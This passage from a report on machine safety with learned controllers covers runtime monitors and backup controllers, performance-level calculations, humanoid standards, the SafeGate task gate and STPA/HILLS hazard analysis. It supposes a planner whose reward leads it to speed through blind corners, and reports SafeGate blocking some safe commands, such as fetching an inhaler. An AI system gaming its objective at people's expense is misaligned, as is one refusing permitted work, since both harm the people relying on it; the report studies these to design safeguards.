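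Jäger and colleagues tested how well a proof holds on hardware. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of a path, as it would have to on a pavement. The backup was a conventional path-following controller, and they calculated in advance the positions and headings from which it could recover. The calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the controller. They then sometimes reversed the main controller's steering to test whether the monitor would switch to the backup early enough.

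In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety calculation, the monitor needed to look only one control step (0.05 s) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. On the real robot, the same look-ahead failed badly. The table totals the results for three curves and three arrangements of backup controllers.

| Look-ahead on the real robot | Times the backup took over | Times the robot exceeded 1 m | Largest deviation |
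|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was valid for its equations, but those left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. A more detailed simulation had suggested that a look-ahead of 0.50 s would be enough, but that was also slightly too short. The 0.75 s value came from trial and error, so it is not guaranteed to work outside the tested conditions. It also made the backup take over so early that the robot never used the outer 0.32 m of its allowed space. For a truck at 2.0 m/s, a look-ahead of 0.75 s would add 1.5 m to the distance at which the backup takes over from the planner.

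The researchers then let a neural network trained to imitate a human driver drive the robot along an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 s. In three runs the backup took over three times, never for longer than 1.05 s, and the largest deviation was 0.41 m. This count excludes activations at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attribute to breaks in the path. The bound interfered very little with this controller, but three runs with a competent controller are a weaker test of the bound than the deliberate faults.

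### A neural controller on a six-tonne machine

Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, applied a switching design inspired by TR 5469 to heavy machinery. Their wheeled robot has electric motors that drive hydraulic pumps, which power the wheels. They report its mass inconsistently, as both 6,000 kg and 4,836 kg. Each side of the robot has a neural network that converts the desired wheel speed into a motor speed. They trained the networks on a million pairs of measurements.

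A monitor compares the measured wheel speed with the desired one. It allows the neural controller an error of 0.04 m/s at the start, shrinking to about 0.02 m/s within ten seconds. If the error exceeds this limit, a robust adaptive controller takes over for the rest of the session. That controller is a conventional control law that adjusts how strongly it responds as errors grow. Its error limit is wider, shrinking from about 0.10 to 0.04 m/s, and the machine shuts down if the error exceeds it.

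| Run | Controller | Path | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural | Circle of 6 m radius, 200 s | None | Error stayed within the narrow limit |
| 2 | Robust | Same circle | Motor commands raised by 8% at 130 s | Error stayed within the wider limit |
| 3 | Neural, then robust | S-shaped path, 180 s | Motor commands raised by 15% at 82 s | Robust controller took over and finished the path |

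The reported switching time in the third run is 80.001 s, two seconds before the disturbance that supposedly caused the switch, so at least one of the two times is wrong. The run still shows that a machine of this size can switch controllers while moving and keep operating. Speed tracking recovered within about two seconds.

The robust controller is less accurate than the neural controller. Once the limits have settled, it needs a limit twice as wide as the neural controller's. In its own test, it overshot the desired speed by about 0.03 m/s at the start and took two to three seconds to settle. Making the switch permanent prevents rapid switching back and forth, but a brief disturbance that triggers the switch leaves the machine less accurate until the session ends, which an operator might find irritating.

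The comparison somewhat favors the robust controller. The neural network receives only the desired speed, so it cannot detect when the machine is moving too fast or too slowly, whereas the robust controller works from the measured error. Part of the robust controller's advantage comes from this feedback, and the experiment does not separate that part from the benefit of switching.

A more important limitation for hazard analysis is that the monitor checks only how closely the machine follows its commanded speed. If a route planner sent the machine towards a worker at exactly that speed, the monitor would register no error. The test speeds were also low. At 0.17 m/s, the highest speed reported around the switch on the left side, a 6,000 kg machine carries about 87 J, less than a twentieth of the truck's energy at 2.0 m/s. None of the runs reached the shutdown limit. In the thesis that includes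 this work, *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025), Heydari Shahna describes the aim as partial integration of AI into heavy machines, which fairly describes what the experiments support.

### Giving the limiting function a performance level

These three studies test whether a limit works when every part is intact. Designers also have to show that the limiting function itself rarely fails, but none of the three studies gives a performance level for its monitor.

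The designers use the risk graph to find the required performance level (PL), as for any other safety function. They assume that the planner commands full speed towards a worker and that nothing limits that speed, so the planner's record does not affect the result. For the truck, the result is PL d if workers could usually step aside.

A more elaborate limit needs more parts, and each part adds to the PFH. Suppose the wheel-speed sensor has a PFH of 1 × 10⁻⁷, the logic unit 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the brake control 2 × 10⁻⁷. A plain speed limit uses only these three, so its PFH is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. An envelope that depends on distance also needs the scanner. If the scanner adds 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is nearly twice the PFH of the plain limit but still within PL d. For designs with one or two channels, ISO/TR 13849-3 gives formulas as an alternative to the simplified procedure in ISO 13849-1.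 A channel is a chain of parts that can carry out the function, so a design with two channels can still act after one has failed.

The software must also be dependable. A reviewer can check the truck's stopping formula by hand, but showing that an optimiser is dependable takes a much longer argument, which has to cover timing. The monitor on the delivery robot took 0.028 ms on average but once took 4.13 ms, almost 150 times as long. This was still less than a tenth of the 50 ms control period, but Jäger and colleagues could not explain the gap and call for a formal timing analysis.

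### Keeping it independent

A limiting function helps only if it works when the learned controller issues a dangerous command. Suppose the planner issues such a command once in 1,000 hours and the limiting function is out of order 0.1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in a million hours. But suppose one dangerous command in ten comes from a fault that also disables the limiting function, such as a failure in a distance sensor that the planner and the limiting function share. The truck would then be unprotected about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Improving the limiting function's other parts would not reduce that rate much.

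A second copy of the planner would not be a reliable monitor, because both copies could make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Under TR 5469, the monitor may use AI, but its developers then have to consider how independent it is from the system it checks.

On the rover, Nesti and colleagues put the neural network on one side of a hypervisor and the monitor, the backup controller and the motor connection on the other, protected side. The network could output a proposed speed but had no direct access to the motors. The protected side, which had no internet connection, also read the lidar first and passed distances to the network. Messages between the two sides rarely took more than 10 microseconds, so the separation added little delay. It did complicate the design, because the protected side needed two processor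 cores of its own and the researchers had to divide the sensor and motor ports between the two sides.

The network and the monitor still ran on one chip. A hypervisor can stop the network from overwriting the monitor's memory, but a chip or power failure could disable both at once. The brakes should therefore apply automatically when the monitor's signal stops. The truck's designers also have to look for shared inputs. If the planner and the limiting function both take the truck's speed from the same wheel sensor, a slipping wheel will give both the wrong speed.

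### How often the function has to act

How much a failure of the limiting function matters also depends on how often the function is needed. Suppose the planner commands a speed above the limit once every two years, and the speed monitor has a 0.01 probability of failing on such a demand. The expected number of failures is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years. DGUV explains that ISO 13849-1 does not cover demands this rare and refers designers to the IEC 61508 series for them.

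Another planner might require the monitor to enforce the limit ten times an hour, or 87,600 times a year if the truck runs continuously. The earlier formula doesn't apply at this rate, so its result of 876 failures a year would be wrong. The 0.01 is the probability that a part has already broken unnoticed when a rare demand arrives. With ten demands an hour, the next demand comes within minutes of a breakdown, so dangerous events occur about as often as the monitor breaks down. PFH measures this breakdown rate, which is below 10⁻⁶ per hour at PL d. The expected number of dangerous events is therefore below 0.009 a year, provided the truck is taken out of service after the first one.

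For a learned planner, it is safer to use PFH even if demands are rare now. Retraining could turn one demand every two years into ten an hour, which would make a calculation based on rare demands invalid. The PFH calculation would still hold, except for parts that wear out with use, such as relays and brakes. Designers have to calculate the failure rates of these parts for the largest number of operations the planner could cause.

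PFH does not cover errors that can occur anew on each demand. If the scanner misses one worker in a hundred because dark clothing reflects too little light, ten encounters an hour would lead to 876 misses a year, even though no part has broken. Each additional demand adds risk from such errors, so a planner that keeps the truck away from people makes it safer even if the limiting function stays the same.

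## Harm that an output bound does not prevent

A machine can injure someone even when its limiting function works as intended. The injury may be unrelated to the quantity being limited, or the limit may depend on a false assumption about the machine, its surroundings or the people nearby.

### Slow, gentle and harmful

Suppose a one-armed robot cleans washrooms. A conventional safety function keeps the arm below 0.25 m/s and its grip too weak to bruise a hand. Under the learned controller, the robot empties a bottle of bleach into a bucket that already holds an acidic descaler, producing chlorine gas. No monitor reacts, because the arm has stayed within every limit, and nobody notices the hazard until someone starts coughing. Under ISO 12100, chlorine poisoning counts as harm, just as a crushing injury does.

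A robot that hands things to people can also cause harm that an output bound does not prevent. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the GRASP robotics lab at the University of Pennsylvania, the engineer George Pappas points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto a hand is not. The arm's speed, its force and the amount of water could be the same in both cases.

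An advocate of bounding would answer that the analyst limited the wrong output. The substances a robot can release are also an output, and the hazard table should have had a row for them. If the cleaning robot carries one sealed tank and cannot grip a bottle, it cannot mix anything, whatever the model outputs. A medicine delivery robot could have locked drawers that open only for the matching patient's wristband.

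This answer works as long as the maker decides what the robot can reach. It fails for a household robot that may open any cupboard, because nobody can list every harmful pairing of objects, and many pairings are harmful only to certain people. For example, a bowl of peanuts is dangerous to a guest who is allergic to them.

### Harm by omission

A learned controller can also hurt people by doing too little. Suppose one sets the speed of an extraction fan above a bench where workers mix paint, and saves energy by slowing the fan when the air is clean. A worker opens a drum of solvent, but the controller does not detect the change and keeps the fan slow, so vapour builds up. Workers get headaches or the vapour catches fire, while the controller's log shows nothing unusual. An upper limit on fan speed does not prevent this harm.

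The designers can still use a bound, but it has to be a minimum. They could require enough airflow at all times to cope with an open drum, or fit a conventional gas detector that switches the fan to full speed. Either measure works whatever the model outputs, although a minimum that high would cancel most of the energy saving.

Other machines have no output that is safe to maintain all the time. A robot that watches over an elderly person at night should call for help after a fall, but it cannot call constantly. Its designers could limit the delay to about an hour by having the robot call if the person does not press a button every hour, but few people would accept being woken that often. Getting help sooner depends on the model recognising the fall, so that recognition becomes a safety function.

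An omission can be hard to notice when a robot appears to be working. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can complete its motions without getting a cup clean, so cleanliness has to be tested separately. On a hospital ward, a robot that wiped the bed rails with a dry cloth would stay within every limit on its movement without disinfecting them. To detect this, the hospital would have to measure how clean the rails were, or at least how much disinfectant the robot had used.

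Even a machine in a safe state can cause harm by omission. If the example truck stops across a fire exit, it is in its safe state, standstill, but it would block people's escape in a fire. The designers could let the truck enter the strip in front of the exit only when the space beyond is free, but it could still break down in the strip.

### Machines that fall when the power goes off

A legged robot has no equivalent of the truck's brakes, which close when the power fails. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by a supplier, describes a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid for which cutting the power could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If such a robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m as it falls, the fall releases about 530 J, roughly the kinetic energy of the example truck at 1 m/s. The robot has this energy even when it stands still, so a speed limit does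 not remove it. If the robot is 1.7 m tall, it can land on anyone within about that distance.

Designers can respond by choosing a different safe state. Digit, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories from the US company Agility Robotics, has a category 1 stop. Its motors keep their power until it has come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit also has a safety controller whose functions meet PL d. These features are recent; according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety.

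A PL d rating for the controller that orders the stop does not cover the robot's ability to stay upright, which also depends on the balance control, the joint motors and the battery. If the balance control is a trained model, the robot needs that model to work properly when somebody orders a stop. The designers could add a conventional backup controller that only makes the robot sit down, but it may not be able to recover a robot that has already tripped.

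Keeping people away from the robot is the bound that still works. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own set of plexiglass walls. Wheels are another option on a flat floor, and Claims Journal describes humanoids with legs as the bigger risk near people.

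#### Where the standards stand

A proposal published by BSI describes a gap in existing standards: ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, on personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites. MIT Technology Review reports that the IEEE Humanoid Study Group considers stability the main safety problem of humanoids. The group's report, *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), has a separate chapter on stability.

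ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics*, the project's public record. The draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part will deal with integrating the robots into particular applications. The draft leaves out inherently dangerous loads, such as acids and bases, so it would not help the maker of a legged robot that handles bleach.

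Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so it should be finished around mid-2028. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so its robots will probably be in use there before the standard is finished. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

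Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that China's industry ministry is considering nine compulsory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. The ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on whether to start these projects, so finished requirements are still some way off.

#### Incidents

Humanoid robots have already gone out of control in public. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports that a humanoid accidentally kicked a child during a martial arts show in China, apparently without serious injury. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) reports that a Unitree H1 veered off course at high speed and crashed in Beijing in August 2026.

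These short news items do not establish whether a trained model was at fault. A fence or a few more metres between the robot and the audience would have prevented the kick, so that incident supports bounding. The sprint is closer to the problem of the missing safe state, because a robot that loses power while running will fall and keep sliding.

### A limit that depends on recognising people

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as its answer to the barriers. The robot uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people, then moves out of the way, stops or sits down. Chief technology officer Pras Velagapudi says its response varies "depending on exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*).

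In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise explains that ordinary mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things. A laser scanner that stops the robot for every object would not be enough, because the humanoid has to distinguish a box it should lift from a person it should avoid. If a trained model makes this distinction, the safety function again depends on predicting the model's behaviour, at usage level A1 of TR 5469.

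If the detector misses a person, the robot carries on and appears to be operating normally, even when everything downstream of the detector works correctly. Suppose the robot meets people 20 times an hour. At performance level d (PL d), hardware faults disable a safety function less than once in a million hours. For missed people to be equally rare, the detector could miss at most one in 20 million encounters. The comparison is rough, since a performance level does not measure misses and not every miss injures somebody, but it gives an idea of how low a miss rate the evidence for the detector has to support.

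A designer could let the learned detector add stops but never cancel one, so that a conventional scanner would still protect people whenever the model failed. However, the machine gains speed or reach only if the detector can relax a limit, and the detector's mistakes can then endanger people.

One metre from something ahead, the truck's safe envelope allows 1.34 m/s for a fixed obstacle but only 0.35 m/s for a person who might approach. Suppose the detector labels a crouching worker as a pallet, and the truck comes within a metre at 1.34 m/s. If the worker then stands up and walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s, and the truck starts its emergency stop at that moment, it still hits the worker at about 1.28 m/s, with about 820 J of kinetic energy.

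Suppliers are trying to make learned detection acceptable to assessors. According to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*, Agility is working with the chipmaker NVIDIA to build NVIDIA's safety hardware and software into Digit's detection system, and an NVIDIA laboratory helps partners prepare for outside certification. NVIDIA cites assessments by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland as confirmation that its car and robot platforms comply with functional safety standards. Such compliance can show that the computer and the development process are sound, but it does not measure how often the detector misses a person. NVIDIA also convenes the work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, the unfinished specification for AI in safety functions, so it is helping to lead work on the rules for systems it supplies.

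### A limit built on the wrong figures

The truck's envelope is calculated for brakes that achieve 1.5 m/s². If they achieve only 1.0 m/s², as in the earlier example of hot, worn brakes, the truck needs 2.6 m to stop from 2.0 m/s instead of 1.93 m. With a scanner field of 1.93 m, the truck reaches the obstacle at 1.15 m/s.

Brakes in perfect condition can fall short by the same amount. They need 1,500 N to slow 1,000 kg at 1.5 m/s². With another 500 kg on the forks, the same force slows the truck at only 1.0 m/s², and the heavier truck hits the obstacle with 1,000 J. Poor grip can also limit braking. Even with all wheels braking, the truck needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.15 to reach 1.5 m/s² on a level floor, and an oily patch with a coefficient of 0.10 would allow only about 1.0 m/s².

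The limiting function reports no fault in either case. The scanner detects the obstacle, the logic triggers braking on time and the brakes close. All the parts can meet PL d even if the calculation they carry out is wrong. The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues tested failed this way when its safety calculation left out wheel slip.

ISO's draft lists damaged floors and variations in the material handled among the causes of malfunction, so designers have to expect such errors. They can weigh the load before each trip, test the brakes at the start of a shift and compare the measured deceleration with the assumed value at every stop. They can also assume a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² from the start, which lowers the top speed to 1.69 m/s if they keep the 1.93 m field.

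A better model of behaviour would not obviously help. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain, so the learned planner may have no more information about the oily patch than the limiting function has. The assumption behind the bound is at least a number that a technician can check. The remaining risk is that conditions change between checks, for example when oil leaks onto the floor.

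### A limit that people switch off

Suppose the truck's cautious envelope stops it 12 times an hour for racks and pallets, and a worker needs 30 seconds each time to walk over and restart it. These stops take up 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Sooner or later somebody will mute the scanner, or leave the truck in a maintenance mode that bypasses it. The truck then has no working protection, although its safety file still lists PL d.

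A designer cannot simply blame the worker who muted the scanner. Under ISO's draft, designers estimating risk must consider whether people could defeat a safeguard and what incentive they would have to do so, for example because it slows production, is difficult to use or prevents a task. The draft's examples of foreseeable misuse include taking the "path of least resistance" and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances.

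Designers can make a limit harder to bypass by locking its settings, logging every bypass and providing a maintenance mode that permits only crawling speed. Workers still have the same incentive to bypass it, though, and a manager who has the password may share that incentive. Designers can also make the limit less irritating, even if that reduces coverage. If workers mute a perfect scanner during one shift in ten, people are unprotected 10% of the time. A less sensitive scanner that misses 2% of dangerous approaches, but that everyone leaves switched on, would protect them better.

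A better planner also helps, because it keeps the truck away from situations that trigger a stop. The calculation holds for any planner, but whether the limit stays in place can depend on how often the planner reaches it, which weakens the claim that a bound makes the model's behaviour irrelevant.

### Checking tasks before a robot carries them out

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language, which a language model turns into a plan or code. Limits on speed and force do not make a command such as "mix everything under the sink" safe, so researchers have tried to check the task itself. GRASP Lab describes three lines of defence, one of which is to give the AI clearer and more explicit rules. Such rules influence the model but cannot force it to comply, so any confidence in them has to come from evidence about its behaviour.

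A stricter proposal comes from Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. Their system, SafeGate, checks a command before the robot starts to plan:

1. A language model looks for hazards. It considers the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving, and each time searches for physical, psychological and operational hazards and for dangerous consequences. It also lists missing information.
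2. The system matches each hazard to a template written by people, which states the conditions that would prevent harm.
3. A fixed rule decides. It rejects the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable. It defers, usually by asking a question, if critical information is missing, if no template fits or if a severe hazard may not be preventable. Otherwise it authorises the command.

For an authorised command, SafeGate compiles the templates into a "contract" of conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and reasons to abort. A solver checks the plan against the contract, and a monitor stops execution if the robot breaks a condition.

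Obi and colleagues tested the first three steps on a benchmark of 230 robot commands, including 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones. The rest were ambiguous, and the right response to them was to ask for more information. The published percentages imply 46 ambiguous commands, which would make the total 229 rather than 230. SafeGate used the language model GPT-4o. They compared it with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own, and with two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands against constraints.

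| System | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands blocked (of 83) | Ambiguous commands deferred (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 | 33 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | Cannot defer |

SafeGate blocked every unsafe command and about 7% of the safe ones. It deferred four of those safe commands and rejected two. GPT-4o alone also blocked every unsafe command, so the benefit of SafeGate's added structure is that the robot remains useful. The comparison with SELP is less fair because SELP's developers assumed that the commands were safe and checked only the plans.

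SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands (last column). It deferred only 13 of the 46 and decided the other 33 without asking, although GPT-4o alone asked about 42. The figure of zero unsafe authorisations does not cover these cases. Even for clearly unsafe commands, zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and that limit holds only if real commands resemble those in the benchmark.

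In a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous scenarios, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The test included no safe scenarios, so a gate that refused everything would have scored as well as SafeGate. The trials on a real robot produced only qualitative results, so nobody has yet measured how often the contracts prevent harm during execution.

A task gate can also cause the problems described above. At SafeGate's rate, somebody who gives a robot 50 safe commands a day would have three or four blocked, and might look for a way around the gate. If the blocked command is to fetch an inhaler, the refusal is a harmful omission. After a violation, the monitor rejects all further actions, so a robot that halts while holding a pan of boiling water has to keep holding it until somebody helps.

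### Whether checking meaning is still bounding

SafeGate's final decision resembles an output bound in that it follows a fixed rule the planner cannot override, but the rule acts on a list of hazards written by a language model. If the model lists a hazard that does not exist, the gate may block a harmless command. If the model omits a real one, no condition for rejecting or deferring applies, and the rule authorises the command by default.

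Under the definition of the output-bounded approach, the limit must hold even if every learned part can output anything. SafeGate meets this test when only the planner is untrusted, at least for conditions that the monitor can measure, but fails when the hazard-finding model is untrusted too, because an empty list from that model would let any command through. The claim that SafeGate stops unsafe commands is therefore a prediction about the hazard-finding model, and the benchmark is evidence for that prediction. The same applies to the learned person detector.

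The contracts are harder to classify. "Stay below 0.25 m/s while holding a knife" is a bound on speed, but a person or system must first identify the object as a knife. Obi and colleagues track properties such as hot, sharp and sealed. A temperature sensor can detect that an object is hot without a trained model. Recognising from camera images that an object is sharp or a bottle is sealed usually requires a trained model, and the condition is then only as reliable as the model's recognition.

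A maker can sometimes replace a judgement about meaning with a measurement. The washroom robot could have a barcode reader and a dispenser that opens only for products on a short approved list, none of which react with each other. No output of the language model could then make the robot mix bleach and descaler. The robot would reject every unlabelled bottle, including harmless ones, and it would still dispense the wrong product if a cleaner had refilled an approved bottle with something else.

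## Identifying hazards by predicting behaviour

When a machine's safety depends on a trained model recognising something, a table of worst-case outputs is of little use to the analyst. The worst output of a person detector is always "nobody there", so the analyst has to find out when and why the model would produce it.

The behaviour-based procedure has five steps. As with the output-bounded procedure, the wording does not come from a standard.

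1. Define the operating conditions in which the model will work.
2. Describe what the model should do in those conditions, and what it must never do.
3. Search for departures from that description that could hurt somebody.
4. Trace each departure to possible causes in the data, the training or the surroundings.
5. Turn each cause into a requirement that somebody can test.

Analysts usually need several rounds, because a cause that turns up in step 4 often points to a condition missing from step 1.

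Automated-driving engineers call the conditions in step 1 an operational design domain. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, recommends defining one for all AI systems, because without it there are too many possible uses to assess the risk. For the truck, the limits of the machine already cover the aisles, the floor and the people. The domain for a camera network needs more detail, because the network's output can change with things that don't affect a motor, such as the colour of the workers' clothes or the shine of plastic wrap on a pallet. Each condition should be specific enough to check, such as "at least 150 lux at floor level" rather than "good lighting". A light sensor can check that condition, but no simple sensor can detect that visitors are wearing unfamiliar clothes. The National Academies warn that if a trained model does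 the checking, its errors could also threaten safety.

For step 2, Khlaaf distinguishes safety requirements, which limit the harm a system may do, from requirements that describe what its makers want it to do. "Never approach a person too fast to stop" is a safety requirement for the truck, while "Deliver pallets by the shortest clear route" is something its makers want. A planner could meet the delivery requirement perfectly and still injure somebody, so Khlaaf criticises AI developers who treat a system as safe because it does what they intended.

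### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for steps 3 and 4. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the premise that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. It cites the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. These signals were expected, but nobody had put them in the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem and looks for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation. It has four steps.

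**Define losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people involved would not accept, including injury, damage and a failed mission, so the term is broader than harm in ISO 12100. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that designers want to prevent and that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. The moving truck is a hazard under ISO 12100 but not in STPA, because the truck has to move to do its work. STPA's term is closer to ISO's "hazardous situation". Two hazards are enough for the example:

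- H-1: the truck is closer to a person than the distance it needs to stop.
- H-2: the truck stands where it blocks other vehicles or an escape route.

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the truck must always keep its stopping distance from people".

The analyst models the control structure by drawing a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. Warehouse software sends orders to the truck's planner, the planner sends commands to the drive and steering, and cameras and wheel sensors send back measurements. Each controller has a control algorithm, which selects commands, and a process model, which is its stored information about what it controls. The planner's process model would include the truck's position and whether the aisle is clear.

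To identify unsafe control actions, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. The table shows this analysis for "continue at speed", the command to hold the truck at 2.0 m/s. At that speed, the truck needs a distance of 4.55 m if a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard | Constraint on the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
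| Not given when needed | The truck is halfway across a forklift lane and stops there for no reason | H-2 | Keep giving the command until the truck has left the lane, unless somebody is in its path |
| Given when unsafe | A worker is kneeling in the aisle ahead | H-1 | Never give the command with a person less than 4.55 m ahead |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The truck has slowed for a crossing and speeds up again before the last worker is clear | H-1 | Give the command only after the crossing is empty |
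| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The command stays in force after a worker has stepped into the aisle | H-1 | Withdraw the command before the person is within 4.55 m |

Small errors in duration can matter a great deal. Suppose a worker stands still in the aisle and the planner holds the command for half a second after the truck comes within its stopping distance, 1.93 m, of the worker. The truck then hits the worker at 1.73 m/s with 1,500 J, three quarters of its full-speed energy.

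The first row is another case of harm by omission. Under STPA, analysts must fill in the table as if no other safeguard existed, because safeguards may not work in the worst case. A separate speed monitor on the truck would therefore not remove any rows.

To identify loss scenarios, the analyst now asks why the planner would give an unsafe command. Its hardware may fail, its control algorithm may be unsuitable, another controller may send it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may not match reality. The analyst also asks why a safe command might have no effect. For example, the planner may withdraw "continue at speed" in time, but the message may not reach the drive.

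### Causes peculiar to learned controllers

A trained policy may have no separate control algorithm and process model to inspect, so *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) looks for loss scenarios by experiment. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts a set of prompts about AI for finding loss scenarios. It stresses that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

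Consider three reasons why the truck's planner might continue at speed towards a worker.

The surroundings may be unfamiliar. If everybody in the training images wore a high-visibility vest, the network may have learned to find vests, and it could miss temporary staff whom the warehouse later hires and who wear white overalls. An alarm for unfamiliar objects might not help, because, as the National Academies explain, a network learns only the features its training task required. If vests were enough to find every person in the training images, the network may have no feature that registers the overalls as unusual. The detector must therefore find people in every kind of clothing the site allows, with and without vests.

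The training objective may reward speed too strongly. Suppose the developers deduct 1 point for each second a delivery takes and 1,000 points for a collision. Slowing down at a blind corner adds three seconds and so loses 3 points. If driving through at full speed causes a collision once in 1,000 times, it loses 1 point on average. A planner that maximises its score will drive through at full speed. To change that, the developers would have to set the collision penalty above 3,000 points. They can check for this fault by placing simulated workers behind blind corners and measuring the truck's approach speed.

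The position estimate may also be stale. If it is half a second old, a truck moving at 2.0 m/s is already a metre further on, and it would start slowing down a metre too late for a slow zone around the packing tables. An ordinary program can have the same problem, but its engineers can add a margin. A planner trained in a simulator with instantaneous positions would not have learned to leave one, and its developers may have no single number to adjust. They can limit the age of the estimate and test the planner with artificial delays. Senczyszyn and colleagues include sensor delays of up to five frames in their test plan, along with noise, blocked views and slow actuators.

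### Guide words for data and labels

Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), HAZOP assumes that risk arises from deviations from what the designers intended. A team of experts applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part of the design.

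Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted the method as HILLS. They applied guide words to the whole machine, then to the development of the model, and finally to its layers. They gave some existing guide words new meanings and added new ones. The truck examples in the table are illustrations.

| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Example for the truck's person detector |
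|---|---|---|
| Part of | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | The labelling rules define a person as somebody standing or walking |
| Less | Too little data | There are few images from the night shift |
| Wrong | Wrong setting or data value | A crouching worker has the label "pallet" |
| Incapable | Some data cannot be labelled | A rack hides most of a worker |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data | Somebody slips doctored images into the training set |

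Their example is an underwater robot that finds a dock and parks in it. For the whole robot, the team considered the deviation "no action", found that losing camera data could cause an erratic path, and proposed acoustic guidance as a remedy. At the development level, they considered "wrong label", found that it could cause poor accuracy, and proposed checking the labels. The team calls such development problems latent hazards because they can hurt somebody only through the machine. An analyst can stop before reaching the network's layers if measures at the higher levels deal with every hazard.

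HILLS links causes between levels partly by matching guide words, so the links depend on the experts' vocabulary, and two experts may choose different words for the same problem.

### Failure modes of the training process

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) fits learned components less naturally. Khlaaf argues that engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas failures in software and AI come from the design. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines a road-vehicle safety standard, argues that machine learning has its own faults, such as a poor training set, but that its failure modes are familiar because most software failures are incorrect outputs. An engineer could quickly list the person detector's failure modes without identifying their causes: it misses somebody, reports somebody who is not there, or gives the wrong position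 or a late answer.

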